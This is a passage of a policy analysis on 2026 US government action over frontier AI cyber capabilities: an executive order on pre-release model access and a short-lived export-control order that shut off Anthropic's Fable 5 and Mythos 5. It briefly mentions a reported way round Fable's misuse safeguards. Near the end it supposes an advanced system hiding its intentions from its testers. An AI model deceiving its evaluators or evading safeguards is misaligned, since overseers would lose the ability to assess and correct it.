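Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. Even so, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reasonably describes a change, since the Trump administration had spent 16 months removing restrictions. Lawyers writing for Mondaq (2026) named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst. The order mentions only "new national security considerations", so the link is an inference, though the order's timing and focus on hacking make it a strong one.

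Industry still had some influence. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed the government 90 days with each model. The law firm A&O Shearman saw the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation.

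Ten days after the signing, the government went much further. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not enforce the order customer by customer, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

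The order had large consequences but little public evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had described, only verbally, a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It also says that other public models could find the same weaknesses, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders could not judge how serious the problem was.

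Danger may not have been the only motive. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had damaged trust. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government of singling it out. But a grudge against Anthropic can't explain everything, because OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request and agreed to let officials screen its users, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026).

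The Commerce Secretary withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But in July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use new models first, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which also quotes a White House official denying that the administration approved releases.

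### Whether a demonstrated threat does what argument could not

The Trump administration mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, but 16 months later it was asking to see models before release, and it briefly forced a company to withdraw two of them. Sunak's government, which had worried openly about extinction, never compelled a company to do anything similar.

Hacking was also an unusually easy danger for a government to act on. Officials needed to believe only that software had flaws and that rivals would exploit them, whether or not they believed in AGI. They could test for the danger, and the NSA already had the staff and the duty to do so. Leaders could talk about catastrophe without a responsible agency or a test, but they used compulsion only when they had both. The 2026 measures therefore support the explanations based on remits and evidence much better than the 2023 turn did.

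Officials also already had a legal tool. According to Just Security, the most likely basis for the Commerce order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The law was available the same year the Pentagon and Congress were first organising themselves for the AI race. There was no model worth stopping then, but the case is another sign that governments find legal tools once they have a reason to look for them.

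After Mythos, the administration still treated AI as a matter of competition and national security, and did not start worrying about loss of control. Trump's order deals with the defence of computer networks and repeats the aim of "global AI dominance", and the Commerce Department acted against foreigners rather than against the model itself. These measures may reduce catastrophic risk, because a successful cyberattack on hospitals or power stations could kill many people, but they would do little about an advanced system that hid its intentions from the people testing it.

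The strength of the evidence for the threat is also open to dispute. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Most of the first evidence came from Anthropic, much as companies had given the first alarming briefings in 2023. If Anthropic had kept quiet about the model, officials might have reacted later or not at all.

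Britain's response in 2026 is harder to interpret. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science and technology ministry that Sunak had created in 2023. The Spectator's *Burnham’s AI shakeup is a shambles* (2026) lamented the loss of a rare success. The closure is weak evidence of how seriously Burnham takes catastrophic risk, and he had other reasons to rearrange his government. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, expected his main difficulty to be balancing priorities at home against sharper competition abroad.

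In Washington, the administration had still not published its voluntary framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not establish which models it covers. Until officials release the framework, outsiders also can't tell whether the government is testing new models for anything besides hacking.
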